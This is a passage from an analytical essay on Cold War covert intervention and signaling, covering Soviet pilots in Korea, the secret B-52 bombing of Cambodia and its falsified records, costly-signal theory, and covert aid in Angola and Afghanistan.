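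The most direct documents that Lineer cites date from November 1953, four months after the armistice. The Eisenhower administration was about to tell the United Nations that the communist side had committed atrocities against prisoners. Charles Norberg, who chaired a government working group on the prisoners, wrote to colleagues that they were "holding back further Soviet participation by actual troops for rebuttal purposes". He gave the agreed figures as up to 20,000 Soviet troops in Korea in the summer of 1951 and up to 10,000 at the end of May 1953. The American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., then told the General Assembly that Soviet officers had been in charge of camps where thousands of prisoners died, but he didn't mention Soviet combat.

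Norberg's memo shows that officials deliberately withheld what they knew. He says they wanted to keep something in reserve for the debate, and he was writing when a public outcry could no longer have widened the war, so the memo reveals little about why Truman's officials had kept quiet in 1951. Carson's book draws on wartime records that Winter-Levy calls "remarkably candid". In them, American policymakers foresaw and then tracked the casualties that covert Soviet and Chinese forces inflicted. These records are strong evidence of what policymakers knew, but they are evidence of motive only where policymakers also wrote down why they said nothing.

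One American operation is hard to reconcile with a policy of silence. In April 1953, the UN Command offered cash to any MiG pilot who defected. It broadcast the offer in Russian, and B-29s dropped leaflets on several Soviet regiments. The Soviet Union jammed the broadcasts. A Russian defector would have been public proof of Soviet involvement, which both governments had spent more than two years avoiding. Perhaps the military wanted the pilots gone badly enough to take that risk. Zaloga believes Soviet pilots stopped flying combat missions after May, though Lineer writes that their corps fought until the armistice in July.

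### Limits that anyone could see

Both sides also kept limits that everyone could see and that did not depend on secrecy. American bombers did not bomb the airfields in Manchuria, including the complex at Antung, where many of the MiGs were based. Soviet ground troops stayed out of the fighting, although the CIA estimated in August 1951 that Moscow could send 13 to 15 divisions within one or two months, enough to force the UN out of Korea.

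The open limits probably helped contain the covert war. Soviet pilots could return to bases that the Americans would not bomb, and UN airfields and troops in the south were safe from Soviet pilots. If either side had attacked the other's bases, it would have been much harder to pass off the fighting as a war among Koreans, Chinese and the UN.

Moscow also learned about American restraint from spies. The British diplomats Donald Maclean and Guy Burgess, both Soviet agents, and their associates told Moscow about the restrictions that kept American commanders from carrying the war into China or the Soviet Union. Hatch and Benson think this may have been the most important information they passed on. Because Moscow had less need to infer these restrictions from American behavior, any account of how the two sides reached an understanding in Korea has to consider spying as well as tacit signals.

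### China's hidden army

China also entered the war in secret, but for a different reason. It wanted to surprise the UN forces.

Washington had plenty of warning that China might intervene in Korea. By September 1950, American analysts reading Chinese civilian telegrams had reported that major military units were moving to Manchuria. China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, told neutral diplomats that China would intervene if UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. American officials grew more worried, but Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, finds that most still thought China would probably increase its covert involvement and stop short of full-scale intervention. A CIA estimate in The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, likewise predicted that intervention in 1950 would probably be confined to "continued covert assistance".

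Chinese troops attacked on 25 October and then broke off contact for a month. Many people have since read the first attack as a warning to turn back, but Hatch and Benson say the intercepts don't establish whether it was one. During the pause, the Americans intercepted an order to send 30,000 maps of Korea to the forces in Manchuria. Army intelligence officers calculated that this was enough for thirty divisions. In late November, China attacked with thirty divisions and drove the UN army south.

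China's secrecy had worked because American commanders did not grasp how large the Chinese force was. Had they understood, they might have stopped or prepared a defense, and China would have lost its advantage. China no longer needed the secret once it had attacked. The Soviet air operation could go on for years after Washington had detected it, because the pilots could still defend the bridges if the Americans knew about them but kept quiet.

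Hiding troops to achieve surprise can also undermine a warning. Zhou tried to deter the UN advance while his army concealed the troops that would have made his threat believable. The American officials who expected China to restrain itself and give only covert help were badly wrong.

China then fought openly for more than two years but called its soldiers volunteers. The State Department estimated that about 680,000 of them were in Korea by July 1952, so the label concealed little. In a cable that Lineer quotes, Mao wrote that the troops would use the title "Volunteer Army" but that China must still be prepared for an American declaration of war. At most, the label gave Washington an excuse not to declare one. This was an unusual open secret, because China admitted that its people were fighting and denied only that its government was at war.

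### Would both sides have held back anyway?

Silence could have kept the war limited only if leaders in Washington and Moscow wanted to avoid a larger war and publicity could have forced them into one.

There is good evidence that the American and Soviet governments wanted to avoid a war with each other. Stalin delayed sending pilots because he feared one. In May 1953, Eisenhower and his advisers discussed options that would have carried the fighting beyond Korea. In the records Lineer quotes, they worry about Soviet intervention, a general war and the loss of their European allies, and they stayed with the existing policy. Weathersby sees the handling of the air war itself as evidence of how strongly both governments wanted to avoid fighting each other. One could conclude that fear of a world war limited the fighting, and that silence about the Soviet pilots was only one effect of that fear.

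Carson could accept all of this, since he thinks even cautious leaders can lose control. A better test of his claim would be a wartime record of officials discussing what they would have to do if the Soviet role became public, or a leak during the war that produced demands for retaliation.

China offers the closest comparison within the same war. Chinese soldiers openly killed large numbers of Americans, yet Truman did not bomb Manchuria and kept the war in Korea, even though Republicans were attacking him heavily as soft on communism. Publicity evidently did not make escalation inevitable. But the comparison is imperfect, because voters might have reacted differently to Soviet pilots, and because China and the Soviet Union had signed a defense treaty in February 1950, so Truman had to fear a Soviet response if he attacked China.

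An earlier clash offers some support for the same conclusion. On 8 October 1950, two American jets strafed an airfield inside the Soviet Union because of a navigational error, damaging parked aircraft, according to the veterans' website Korean War Educator. The Air Force punished the pilots, and the Soviet Union did not respond militarily. But a single mistake is much easier to forgive than a campaign that lasts for years, so the incident is only weak evidence of what would have happened if the air war had become public.

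The strongest support for Carson is that the Truman administration left Soviet pilots out of its propaganda. It blamed Moscow for starting and directing the war and, as Lineer puts it, accused the Soviet Union of "every sin except for direct combat involvement". Protecting the intercepts may explain part of that omission. But the omission is unlikely to have been accidental, and it suggests that officials thought Soviet pilots would anger the public in a way that Soviet weapons and advisers had not. Silence probably made it easier for Truman to keep the war limited, though given how he handled the open war with China, he may well have managed to do so without it.

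## Laos, Cambodia and North Vietnam

The Soviet air operation in Korea was a covert part of an otherwise open war. The Vietnam War had several such operations at once, on both sides, and whether governments admitted or denied them depended largely on which country they took place in.

| Place | Who was fighting | What their governments said |
|---|---|---|
| South Vietnam | American ground and air forces | Admitted it |
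| | North Vietnamese army | Denied it |
| North Vietnam | American bombers, until a halt in October 1968 | Admitted it |
| | Soviet and Chinese troops | Publicized their aid, but not their troops' part in combat |
| Laos | Local forces backed by the CIA, American aircraft and small American ground teams | Would not comment on the bombing; denied having troops there |
| | North Vietnamese army | Denied it |
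| Cambodia | Small American ground teams from 1966; American B-52 bombers in 1969 and 1970 | Concealed it |

### The covert half of Johnson's war

President Johnson could fight covertly in Laos, but he could not have hidden a ground war as large as the one in South Vietnam or years of bombing in the North. In 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union, China, North Vietnam and other governments agreed that Laos would be neutral and that foreign troops would leave. North Vietnam kept troops there anyway and used trails through southern Laos to supply its war in the South. The United States bombed the trails, and the CIA supported a local army that included many soldiers from the Hmong minority.

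In Goddard's roundtable, Carson cites Johnson in the Vietnam War as an example of a leader who used open operations to satisfy the public and covert ones for riskier work. An open campaign in Laos would have extended the war to another country and publicly broken an agreement that Moscow and Beijing had signed. But the agreement also gave Johnson a legal motive for secrecy, like the one Poznansky describes. Either motive could explain the secrecy, so the secrecy alone doesn't show which mattered more.

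Hanoi could hardly have missed the covert war, because its own soldiers were fighting in it. Seriously accusing the United States of violating Laotian neutrality would have drawn attention to its own army in Laos. The Soviet Union and China both had an interest in protecting their ally from the same charge. These are inferences from what each government stood to lose. There is much less direct evidence of what Soviet and Chinese leaders knew about American operations in Laos, or how they decided what to say about them.

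William Sullivan, who was leaving Laos after more than four years as American ambassador, evidently believed that Hanoi was observing some limits. In a gloomy telegram to Washington in March 1969, he doubted that Laos could survive another offensive intact if the North Vietnamese pushed as hard as they had that year and also dropped their "political restraints". The telegram is printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume VI*, a collection of declassified documents.

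Those limits did little for the people doing the fighting, since a war that is limited for the great powers can still be close to total for a small country. Sullivan wrote that the war had wiped out practically a whole generation of Hmong fighting men, and that boys of 14 and 15 were filling their units.

### Soviet and Chinese troops in North Vietnam

The Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam with surface-to-air missiles and sent specialists to train the crews, and some Soviet troops operated the missiles themselves. Dan Reiter notes in Goddard's roundtable that historians still don't know how much of the Soviets' work was training and how much was fighting, or how much combat flying Soviet pilots did. China sent engineers to repair roads and railways, and antiaircraft units to defend them. According to Chinese accounts, China sent about 320,000 people in total between 1965 and 1969, though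 far fewer were there at any one time.

American officials probably knew about these troops, as Winter-Levy says rival powers often did in Carson's cases, but they tended to talk about equipment. In March 1969, a top secret summary listed the points on which government agencies agreed. One was that "Soviet and Chinese supplies" had enabled the enemy to carry on, but the list didn't mention Soviet or Chinese troops.

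Washington also had a reason for tact that it had lacked in Korea, when Truman's officials blamed Moscow for almost everything except combat. By 1969, the United States was negotiating with North Vietnam in Paris and wanted Soviet help. When American officials expected a new offensive that February, they took their warning to the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin. The State Department said they went to him because his government had helped bring about the talks and the bombing halt. A public campaign against Soviet missile crews would have conflicted with asking for Soviet help.

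The Chinese troops in North Vietnam may also have signaled that an American invasion would risk war with China. American leaders remembered that China had entered the Korean War in 1950 as their army approached its border, and they never invaded North Vietnam. The troops would have made the danger of another Chinese intervention look more immediate. But the memory of Korea might have been enough to deter an invasion without them, so it is hard to say how much difference they made.

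The record has gaps on the American side of the war too. Reiter mentions that even Norway secretly sent a token force. If a small democracy could keep that out of the standard histories, historians may well have missed other contributions.

### A deliberate strike disguised as a mistake

American documents reveal far more about Cambodia. The country was nominally neutral, but its ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, had broken off relations with the United States in 1965 and let Vietnamese communist forces use bases near the border, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017). On 9 February 1969, three weeks after Richard Nixon became president, General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, asked permission to bomb a communist headquarters in Cambodia with B-52s.

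The American ambassador in Saigon endorsed the idea in a telegram to the secretary of state, William Rogers. This was inconvenient because diplomats who might oppose the raid now knew about it. The White House had Rogers tell the ambassador to drop the matter because the president was about to visit Europe. At the same time, Abrams received a secret message through military channels telling him to keep planning, so the administration was hiding the operation from its own diplomats before it had decided to go ahead.

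On 19 February, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sent the president a memo comparing an open attack with "a covert strike officially categorized as a mistake". He considered each under three conditions: no provocation, a large attack on a South Vietnamese city, and a local attack near the border.

An open strike would be honest and send Moscow a strong signal that Nixon was determined to settle the war. But it might force the Soviets to react strongly, and Sihanouk could not ignore it. Nixon would also face charges at home of widening the war. If the United States called the strike a mistake, Moscow could publicly accept that explanation. Kissinger concluded that a covert strike would show the Soviets that the administration was serious "without forcing them to take a public stance against our attack".

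Few official documents describe covert signaling this clearly. But the signal would work only if Soviet leaders saw that the cover story was false and then pretended to believe it. If they really believed the raid was a navigational error, they would learn nothing about American resolve.

The memo also lists domestic risks. Rogers's staff might claim deception, the public might demand that somebody in the military take the blame for the "mistake", and Congress might investigate. In preparation, Kissinger recommended letting Abrams bomb up to the Cambodian border on the South Vietnamese side.

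The communist offensive began on 23 February with more than 160 coordinated attacks across South Vietnam, and Nixon ordered the strike on his way to Europe. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected, writing that too many people knew about the plan for anyone to believe it was an accident, and that openly admitting an attack on a neutral country would be just as difficult. Nixon called off the strike after Laird suggested waiting for heavier enemy attacks, which would give the administration some cover with Congress and the press.

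### The Breakfast plan

Rockets hit Saigon again in mid-March. On the afternoon of 15 March, Nixon ordered the raid, now code-named Breakfast, and instructed that the State Department be told only when it was too late to stop it. Two hours later, Kissinger told Laird by phone that there was to be "no public comment at all from anyone at any level". The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, holds the note of the call.

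Kissinger had given up on the accident. In a plan dated 16 March, he proposed a sequence that would combine an open attack with a secret one:

1. American forces would openly attack North Vietnamese troops in the demilitarized zone between North and South Vietnam. Officials would let reporters conclude that this was the response to the rockets.
2. Twelve hours later, B-52s would bomb Cambodia. The military command in Saigon would announce a routine raid on targets along the border, without identifying them.
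3. If reporters asked about Cambodia, spokesmen would neither confirm nor deny anything, as they already did about Laos, and would say that the matter was under investigation.
4. The United States would ask North Vietnam for private peace talks.

Kissinger wrote that Hanoi was "likely to recognize the action as our response, without a public statement". He thought a statement would make Hanoi more likely to retaliate and Cambodia and the Soviet Union more likely to protest. He meant the strike to show Hanoi that it could not shell cities without reprisal. Together with the offer of talks, it would also show Moscow that Nixon wanted to end the war and that "things may get out of hand". He also expected the South Vietnamese government to accept private talks more readily after a show of force.

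According to the phone notes in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the decision, Rogers opposed the open half of the plan, and Laird advised Nixon not to overrule him for so little advantage. Nixon agreed, so the secret raid went ahead without the visible attack that was supposed to distract the public and let Cambodia play the raid down.

The same notes record Kissinger telling Laird that Nixon had approved something "he cannot ever avow". Yet under Kissinger's plan of the same day, officials would never deny attacking Cambodia. If Sihanouk made a routine protest, they would confirm the raid, apologize and offer compensation. The administration seems to have started the bombing without settling how secret it would be.

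### Nobody complains

On 18 March, 48 B-52s bombed the target. That evening in Washington, Kissinger and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed the results. Wheeler reported large secondary explosions, which suggested that the bombs had hit stored ammunition, and said North Vietnamese fighters had gone back to China in "a high state of alarm". Kissinger said that if Hanoi retaliated "without any diplomatic screaming, we are in the driver's seat".

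Neither Hanoi nor Sihanouk protested. In a later account that *The Shadow War* quotes, Kissinger said the administration had "firmly anticipated" a reaction from one of them and had meant to acknowledge the first strike once it came. His plan of 16 March is largely consistent with his account. The silence was therefore not part of the original design, but Washington continued bombing when no protest came.

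Hanoi probably kept quiet because it denied having troops in Cambodia, so it could not easily complain that the Americans were bombing them. Sihanouk's reasons are less clear. Kissinger said that the prince treated the bombing as no concern of his because it fell on areas that the North Vietnamese had completely taken over. Sihanouk was not usually discreet. Earlier that winter, Rogers had warned Nixon that Sihanouk was "notorious for making everything he gets public". He may have been happy to see someone else attack North Vietnamese troops he did not want in Cambodia. He was also interested in restoring relations with the United States, and Rogers was recommending a formal declaration of respect for Cambodia's neutrality and territory as a first step.

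When the bombing became public in 1973, Sihanouk denied the administration's claim that he had requested or authorized it, according to *This Day In History*. His denial is consistent with his silence in 1969, since a ruler can choose not to object to something he never approved. Kissinger also had an obvious interest in presenting that silence as consent.

The raids stayed strictly secret for less than two months, until *The New York Times* reported them on 9 May 1969. The administration did not confirm the story, and it ordered wiretaps to find the source, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation MENU Begins*. The public reacted little, and the bombing continued for another year. It had become an open secret to careful newspaper readers, though most people probably forgot about it.

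### What Congress was not told

Breakfast became the first of a series of target areas, and the whole campaign was called Operation Menu. In 14 months, B-52s dropped more than 100,000 tons of bombs on Cambodia. TIME's *More Revelations on Bombing*, a report on the 1973 Senate hearings, puts the number of unreported missions at 3,630, while American Heritage's *Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman* gives 3,695 attacks.

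The military kept false records to hide so many flights. A memo from Wheeler dated 20 November 1969, which Laird initialed, proposed sending 41 B-52s to Cambodia while others struck cover targets in South Vietnam and Laos. Wheeler wrote that the cover strikes would resemble normal operations and provide "a credible story for replies to press inquiries". Hal Knight, an Air Force major who supervised radar crews in South Vietnam, helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions so that strikes in Cambodia appeared to have taken place elsewhere.

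This went well beyond refusing to comment. General Bruce Palmer, who had held a senior command in Vietnam, later complained that the system forced soldiers to lie about a legitimate operation. In a passage quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wrote that the secrecy had "nothing to do with keeping the operations secret from the enemy".

In the spring of 1973, the Senate Armed Services Committee received detailed statistics on the air war. Edwin Moise, a historian who compiled a guide to the hearings for Clemson University, notes that the senators were "somewhat annoyed" when they soon learned that the figures were incomplete. In July, Knight told the committee what he had done. It held hearings from 16 July to 9 August, and the Pentagon acknowledged that Nixon and Laird had authorized the raids.

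Laird denied ordering any falsification. When the committee released the Wheeler memo, he said he had approved only a special reporting procedure. Kissinger denied knowing about the false records.

George Moses, a former Air Force captain, also testified that he had falsified reports of fighter-bomber raids as much as 100 miles inside Cambodia after the American invasion of 1970. Wheeler had previously told the senators that such attacks stayed within 30 miles of the border. Former Special Forces soldiers described ground patrols in Laos and Cambodia going back to 1966. According to a State Department telegram summarizing the press coverage, they mainly scouted, checked bomb damage and captured prisoners, though in Laos they sometimes attacked military targets. Senator Strom Thurmond insisted that these were not combat troops. One former sergeant testified that two teams had been on the ground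 in Laos in 1971 while the president was saying that no Americans were there.

The secret bombing of Cambodia had limited consequences for Nixon. In 1974, the House Judiciary Committee considered an article of impeachment over it but rejected the article, and Nixon resigned over Watergate. No court stopped the bombing, which was no longer secret by 1973 and continued until a deadline that August.

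### The message and its effects

Hanoi almost certainly knew who had bombed its bases, and the withdrawal of its fighters to China suggests that it took the first raid seriously. It is less clear whether Hanoi understood the raid as a reply to the shelling of Saigon, since the Americans never told it so and dropped the plan for an open attack, which would have made the connection plainer. The evidence is weakest for Moscow, the main audience in the February memo, because the American papers show only what Kissinger wanted the Soviets to conclude.

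The raids do not seem to have changed North Vietnamese policy much. The bases survived well enough that the United States and South Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1970 to attack them on the ground. Hanoi did not accept a draft peace agreement until October 1972, and the signing followed in January 1973, after South Vietnam's objections reopened the talks. Nixon apparently thought he had not yet made his point, because he tried other secret signals within months. The National Security Archive's *Movement and Madman* (2023) describes a mining exercise in the spring and summer of 1969, which he intended as a ruse to make Hanoi think the United States was about to mine Haiphong harbor.

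American officials already had two reasons to expect disappointment. The agencies agreed in March 1969 that Hanoi was trying to stay independent of Moscow, so a frightened Soviet government might have been unable to help. The ambassador in Saigon also believed that the communists were counting almost entirely on the American public's disenchantment with the war. If he was right, a raid that the president had to hide from voters could easily have encouraged Hanoi to wait, by suggesting that their patience was limited.

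The argument that secrecy limited the war rests mainly on the planning documents. Kissinger expected an announcement to force responses from Hanoi, Phnom Penh and Moscow. No announcement was made, and there was no public confrontation with any of them. This fits the part of Carson's theory about rivals who prefer not to be challenged openly. The Vietnam chapter of his book stops in 1968, so Cambodia is a useful case from outside his sample.

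The Cambodia case fits badly with the other part of Carson's theory, which expects leaders to fear hawks who will demand retaliation. The officials planning the raid worried about domestic critics who would accuse Nixon of widening the war and push for a quick withdrawal. Rogers objected on domestic grounds, and Laird was concerned about Congress and the press. Abram Shulsky's review of Carson lists hiding a war from doves among the ordinary reasons for covert intervention, and it was clearly one of the main reasons in Cambodia.

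Later events also make it doubtful that publicity would have caused a much larger war. The *Times* report in May 1969 did not lead to one. In 1970, Nixon announced on television that he was sending troops into Cambodia, and neither the Soviet Union nor China entered the war in response. The invasion was a far greater provocation than an admitted air raid would have been, although the comparison is imperfect because Sihanouk had just lost power to Lon Nol, a pro-American general who had no wish to defend the bases.

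At most, secrecy probably made the first months of bombing easier for Hanoi, Moscow and Sihanouk to ignore. That doesn't explain why the administration kept the secret for three years after the campaign ended, when Sihanouk was out of power and American troops had already fought openly in Cambodia. By then the people who still didn't know were mostly Americans, and the false records hid from them that their government had extended the war to another country.

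## Why a rival can believe an action that is never announced

Kissinger expected the secret bombing of Cambodia to convince Hanoi and Moscow that Nixon was serious. Most research on threats gives reason to doubt that it would. A government in a dispute gains by seeming more determined than it is, and its rival knows this. The rival therefore learns very little from words alone, because a bluffing government would say the same things. The usual solution is a costly signal, an action so expensive or risky that a government with little at stake would not take it.

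Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can tie their own hands by making a commitment that would be painful to break. If a president promises on television to defend an ally, the president loses nothing while the ally is safe, but voters may punish the president for doing nothing after an attack. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. A leader can also sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which uses up money whether or not the rival attacks.

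In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands. They lose nothing by making a public promise if the rival gives way, while a mobilization costs money even when it works. But tying hands also makes war more likely, because leaders find it hard to back down from a public promise.

Voters cannot punish a president for abandoning a program they have never heard of, so covert action does little to commit a sponsor to continuing. But a sponsor can also signal resolve by sinking costs, which does not require an audience at home. The rival only has to see that the sponsor has spent the resources, and rivals usually detect covert military aid.

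Weapons for rebels are not a pure sunk cost, though. Under Fearon's definition, quoted in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), a sunk cost must not change "the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing in a challenge". Military preparations usually do change it. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilizing troops also makes victory more likely, which gives a leader more reason to fight. Arming rebels has a similar effect, because a sponsor whose side is stronger has more to gain by continuing. In Slantchev's model, unlike Fearon's, leaders sometimes bluff, so a rival has reason to be a little skeptical even of an expensive program.

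Quek adds a category called installment costs, which a government will have to pay in the future whatever its rival does, such as the cost of maintaining a foreign base. A covert program needs new money every year, so it is convincing partly because the rival expects the sponsor to keep paying. In Quek's experiments, participants found a cheap sunk-cost signal no more credible than a free one, but they found an expensive one much more credible. The pattern was the same for installment costs. If governments judge signals the same way, a very small covert program may do nothing to convince a rival.

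### Three costs of acting in secret

Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that the rival and the local ally can both understand a covert intervention and believe what it implies about the sponsor's resolve. They give three reasons why the two would believe it.

The sponsor's most obvious cost is the money it spends on weapons and training, which it cannot recover. It also risks counter-escalation, in which the rival sends more help to its own side or attacks the country through which the weapons pass. A leader who goes ahead despite strong domestic opposition also risks a scandal, and so shows the rival that he or she is more willing to fight than those opponents are.

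An example with invented numbers shows how large these costs have to be. Suppose that persuading the rival of the sponsor's resolve raises the sponsor's chance of success by 0.4. Persuading the rival is then worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 to a resolute state that values success at 100, but only 0.4 × 30 = 12 to an irresolute state that values it at 30. The rival can therefore use a program to tell the two apart only if it costs between 12 and 40.

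| Cost of the program | Resolute state's net gain | Irresolute state's net gain | What the rival can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 4 | Nothing, because either state would pay |
| 20 | 20 | −8 | The sponsor is resolute |
| 50 | −10 | −38 | Neither state would pay this merely to be believed |

The cost can include risks as well as money. Suppose the weapons cost only 8, but there is a 5 percent chance of a counter-escalation that would cost 120 and a 10 percent chance of a scandal that would cost 60. The expected cost is 8 + 6 + 6 = 20, which is enough. Sending cheap weapons can therefore be a convincing signal if doing so is dangerous.

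The rival has to know roughly what the program costs and how high a cost an irresolute state would accept. Secrecy makes both harder to judge. A rival that counts the rifles but does not know about the political risk might put the cost at 8 and learn nothing about the state's resolve.

O'Rourke thinks each of the three costs could just as well be a sign of weakness, and she asks why a rival should see resolve in a state that chose the cheaper and safer option. Covert action is cheaper than open intervention, and a government does not have to account for the money in public. Carson himself argues elsewhere that states act covertly to make escalation less likely. And a leader who hides a program from voters may drop it when they find out.

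A rival can believe a covert action partly because it is a step an irresolute state would be unwilling to take, even if stronger signals are available. Covert aid can be less risky than sending an army and still much riskier than doing nothing. Carson and Yarhi-Milo add that when something rules out open intervention, observers will compare covert action with diplomacy or inaction. Carson would also interpret the choice of covert means as restraint rather than weakness.

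But O'Rourke is right that covert action limits what the rival can conclude. If the example also includes a state that values success at 200, that state would pay up to 80 to persuade the rival, so it could afford an open intervention costing 60. A rival that sees a covert program costing 20 can rule out the state that values success at 30, but it cannot tell whether the sponsor values success at 100 or 200. If open intervention was available and likely to work better, the rival may reasonably guess 100. O'Rourke believes these conditions held in most American interventions of the Cold War, including those in Guatemala and Chile. In such cases, covert action probably signals that the sponsor wants to win if it can do so at low cost.

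Carson told E-International Relations that mutual silence may encourage intervention, because a state that trusts its rival not to expose it runs less risk. The lower risk also makes the intervention less convincing as a signal. If both governments are confident that covert aid will not lead to escalation, the sponsor can no longer show resolve by risking escalation. The signal then has to depend on money and domestic risk, or on dangers that remain even when both sides keep quiet.

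### Angola in 1975

Carson and Yarhi-Milo test their argument on American and Soviet interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. Angola was a Portuguese colony due to become independent on 11 November 1975. Three nationalist movements, all with foreign sponsors, wanted to govern it, and that January they agreed at Alvor, in Portugal, to share power until an election.

| Movement and leader | Main outside help | Main route for the aid |
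|---|---|---|
| MPLA, Agostinho Neto | Soviet and Yugoslav arms; Cuban instructors, then troops | Republic of the Congo |
| FNLA, Holden Roberto | American money and arms; Chinese arms and instructors | Zaire |
| UNITA, Jonas Savimbi | American arms and money; South African troops | Zambia and Zaire |

American aid began very small. According to Blum, a strong critic of the CIA, the agency had paid Roberto $10,000 a year since 1969. On 22 January 1975, a week after the announcement of the Alvor agreement, the committee that approved covert operations let the CIA give him $300,000 for political but not military activities. Blum points out that such a gift frees other money for weapons. In March, the FNLA attacked the MPLA's headquarters. The history website Bunk describes Washington's public support for the agreement as a cover for the renewed aid.

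In July, President Ford approved a program of several million dollars. It included weapons, extended American support to UNITA, and eventually grew to about $32 million.

Washington could easily see the other side's aid. In a secret memo earlier that year, Ford's White House staff told him that the Soviets and Chinese were "playing an active, clandestine role" in support of their own candidates. Another briefing paper, held by the Ford Library, proposed a diplomatic effort to reduce the flow of Soviet and Yugoslav arms to the MPLA, but warned that American leverage over Moscow was limited. The State Department later gave senators an account of Soviet arms deliveries before January 1975, which is included in the U.S. Senate's hearing record, *Angola* (1976).

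These officials noticed covert aid and expected that the Soviet Union was unlikely to back down, as Carson and Yarhi-Milo would predict. But it is difficult to know how much the aid contributed to that judgment. Kissinger already regarded the MPLA as a Soviet proxy, and he might have thought Moscow was determined whatever aid it sent.

The local allies' beliefs are easier to infer, because they had to decide whether to help. American officials were trying to enlist Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, to pass aid to Roberto and Savimbi. At a 1975 meeting recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*, a CIA official reported that Zambia's president, Kenneth Kaunda, had agreed to send arms to Savimbi. Kaunda was taking a risk, so he presumably expected American support to last. But he also had his own reasons for wanting to keep the MPLA from taking full control, and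 might have helped Savimbi even if he had doubted the Americans.

At the same meeting, the CIA told Kissinger that the program would not necessarily give its side military superiority over Neto's troops. Kissinger asked whether the United States should send advisers or more aid, and said, "Our purpose is not to spend dollars, but to prevail." He wanted the weapons to win the war, whereas a leader who wanted only to sink costs would have been satisfied once the money was spent. He may well have wanted to show Moscow his resolve too, but both aims required the same shipments, so a Soviet analyst could not have told from the shipments alone which he was after.

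O'Rourke also objects that the target may not know an intervention is meant as a signal, because states also act covertly to save money, achieve surprise or hide hypocrisy. The target may not need to know this to make a simple inference about resolve. If an irresolute state would not have funded the program, the program is evidence of resolve whatever the sponsor intended. The sponsor's intention matters more when the message is specific, such as an offer to stop if the other side stops, which a rival cannot infer from a shipment of rifles.

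Some covert actions do come with an explanation. Hanni's *Intelligence and strategic communication* describes how agents of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, killed the Latvian Nazi collaborator Herberts Cukurs in Uruguay in 1965. They left documents about his crimes and a letter in the form of a verdict, signed "Those Who Will Never Forget". Other Nazi fugitives would have understood the warning even without Israel's name on it. In Angola, the obvious way to explain the aid was through private talks, and Kissinger did communicate with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about the war. Any agreement between them about what the aid meant could therefore have come from diplomacy as well as from tacit signals.

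An analysis in Small Wars Journal argues that neither Washington nor Moscow thought Angola was particularly important, but that unintended signals and misunderstandings led both to increase their involvement until sporadic violence became a conventional war. If so, each government did draw conclusions from the other's covert aid but overestimated how much the other cared about Angola.

A costly signal is supposed to prevent that mistake, but it may have failed in Angola because the two governments were spending money to protect their general reputations. Carson and Yarhi-Milo recognize that resolve can be narrow, concerning one dispute, or broad, concerning how a state behaves everywhere. Aid worth $32 million might accurately show that Ford and Kissinger cared about looking firm after losing Vietnam, but a rival would be wrong to take it as a measure of American interest in Angola itself.

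Domestic politics made the American signal both stronger and weaker. In *SFRC Subcommittee Hearing on Angola*, a telegram to Kissinger, Deputy Secretary of State Ingersoll (1975) reports on a closed hearing he attended on 28 July. Senator Dick Clark, who chaired the Africa subcommittee and became the program's best-known opponent, was the only senator to stay for the full hour and three quarters. Ford and Kissinger kept expanding a secret war while Congress was asking about Angola. By Carson and Yarhi-Milo's reasoning, this political danger should have made Ford and Kissinger's resolve more credible.

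In December, after the press had reported the program, the Senate voted to cut off its funding, and the House agreed the following month. By then, Soviet weapons and a rapidly growing Cuban army had given the MPLA the advantage. Angola fits O'Rourke's suspicion that a leader will have to back down once an unpopular operation comes to light. By taking a political risk, Ford showed that he was willing to continue, but the opposition that made it a risk was also a reason to doubt that he could.

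Carson and Yarhi-Milo's point about constraints also applies to Angola. Nobody expected the United States to send troops so soon after Vietnam, so the sensible comparison was between covert aid and no aid. By that standard, the program showed some resolve, though far less than Cuba showed by sending tens of thousands of soldiers.

### Afghanistan, from cash to Stinger missiles

The American program in Afghanistan began even more cautiously and later became enormous. Communists had seized power in April 1978, and by the following spring they faced a widespread rebellion. American officials first discussed covert help for the rebels on 6 April 1979, shortly after a revolt in the western city of Herat. They considered sending weapons but concluded that military aid might "provoke vigorous Soviet countermeasures", according to VOA (2025), the American government's international broadcaster.

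On 26 June, the Special Coordination Committee agreed on non-military support. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that the committee planned to tell Saudi Arabia and encourage it to contribute, and put off the more ambitious options until it could judge Pakistan's reaction. On 3 July, President Carter authorized up to $695,000 for propaganda, cash and non-lethal supplies, of which the CIA had allocated $575,000 by mid-August. The CIA also ran a press campaign against the Afghan government, placing 145 major items in the media of 35 countries, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*.

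The historian Conor Tobin, whose work VOA quotes, concludes that the officials were being cautious, though some writers have claimed that Carter was trying to lure the Soviet Union into an invasion. The discussions also support the idea that lethal aid sends a different message from nonlethal aid. The officials treated weapons as the dangerous step, and a Soviet observer could reasonably have done the same. Even the irresolute state in the earlier example could have risked the program of July 1979.

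The Soviet Union invaded in the last week of December. On 28 December, Carter signed an order authorizing "lethal military" aid to "the Afghan opponents of the Soviet intervention", as quoted in The News International, a Pakistani newspaper. The United States had rejected such aid as too risky that summer. But American weapons could no longer provoke an invasion that had already happened, and the main danger now was to Pakistan.

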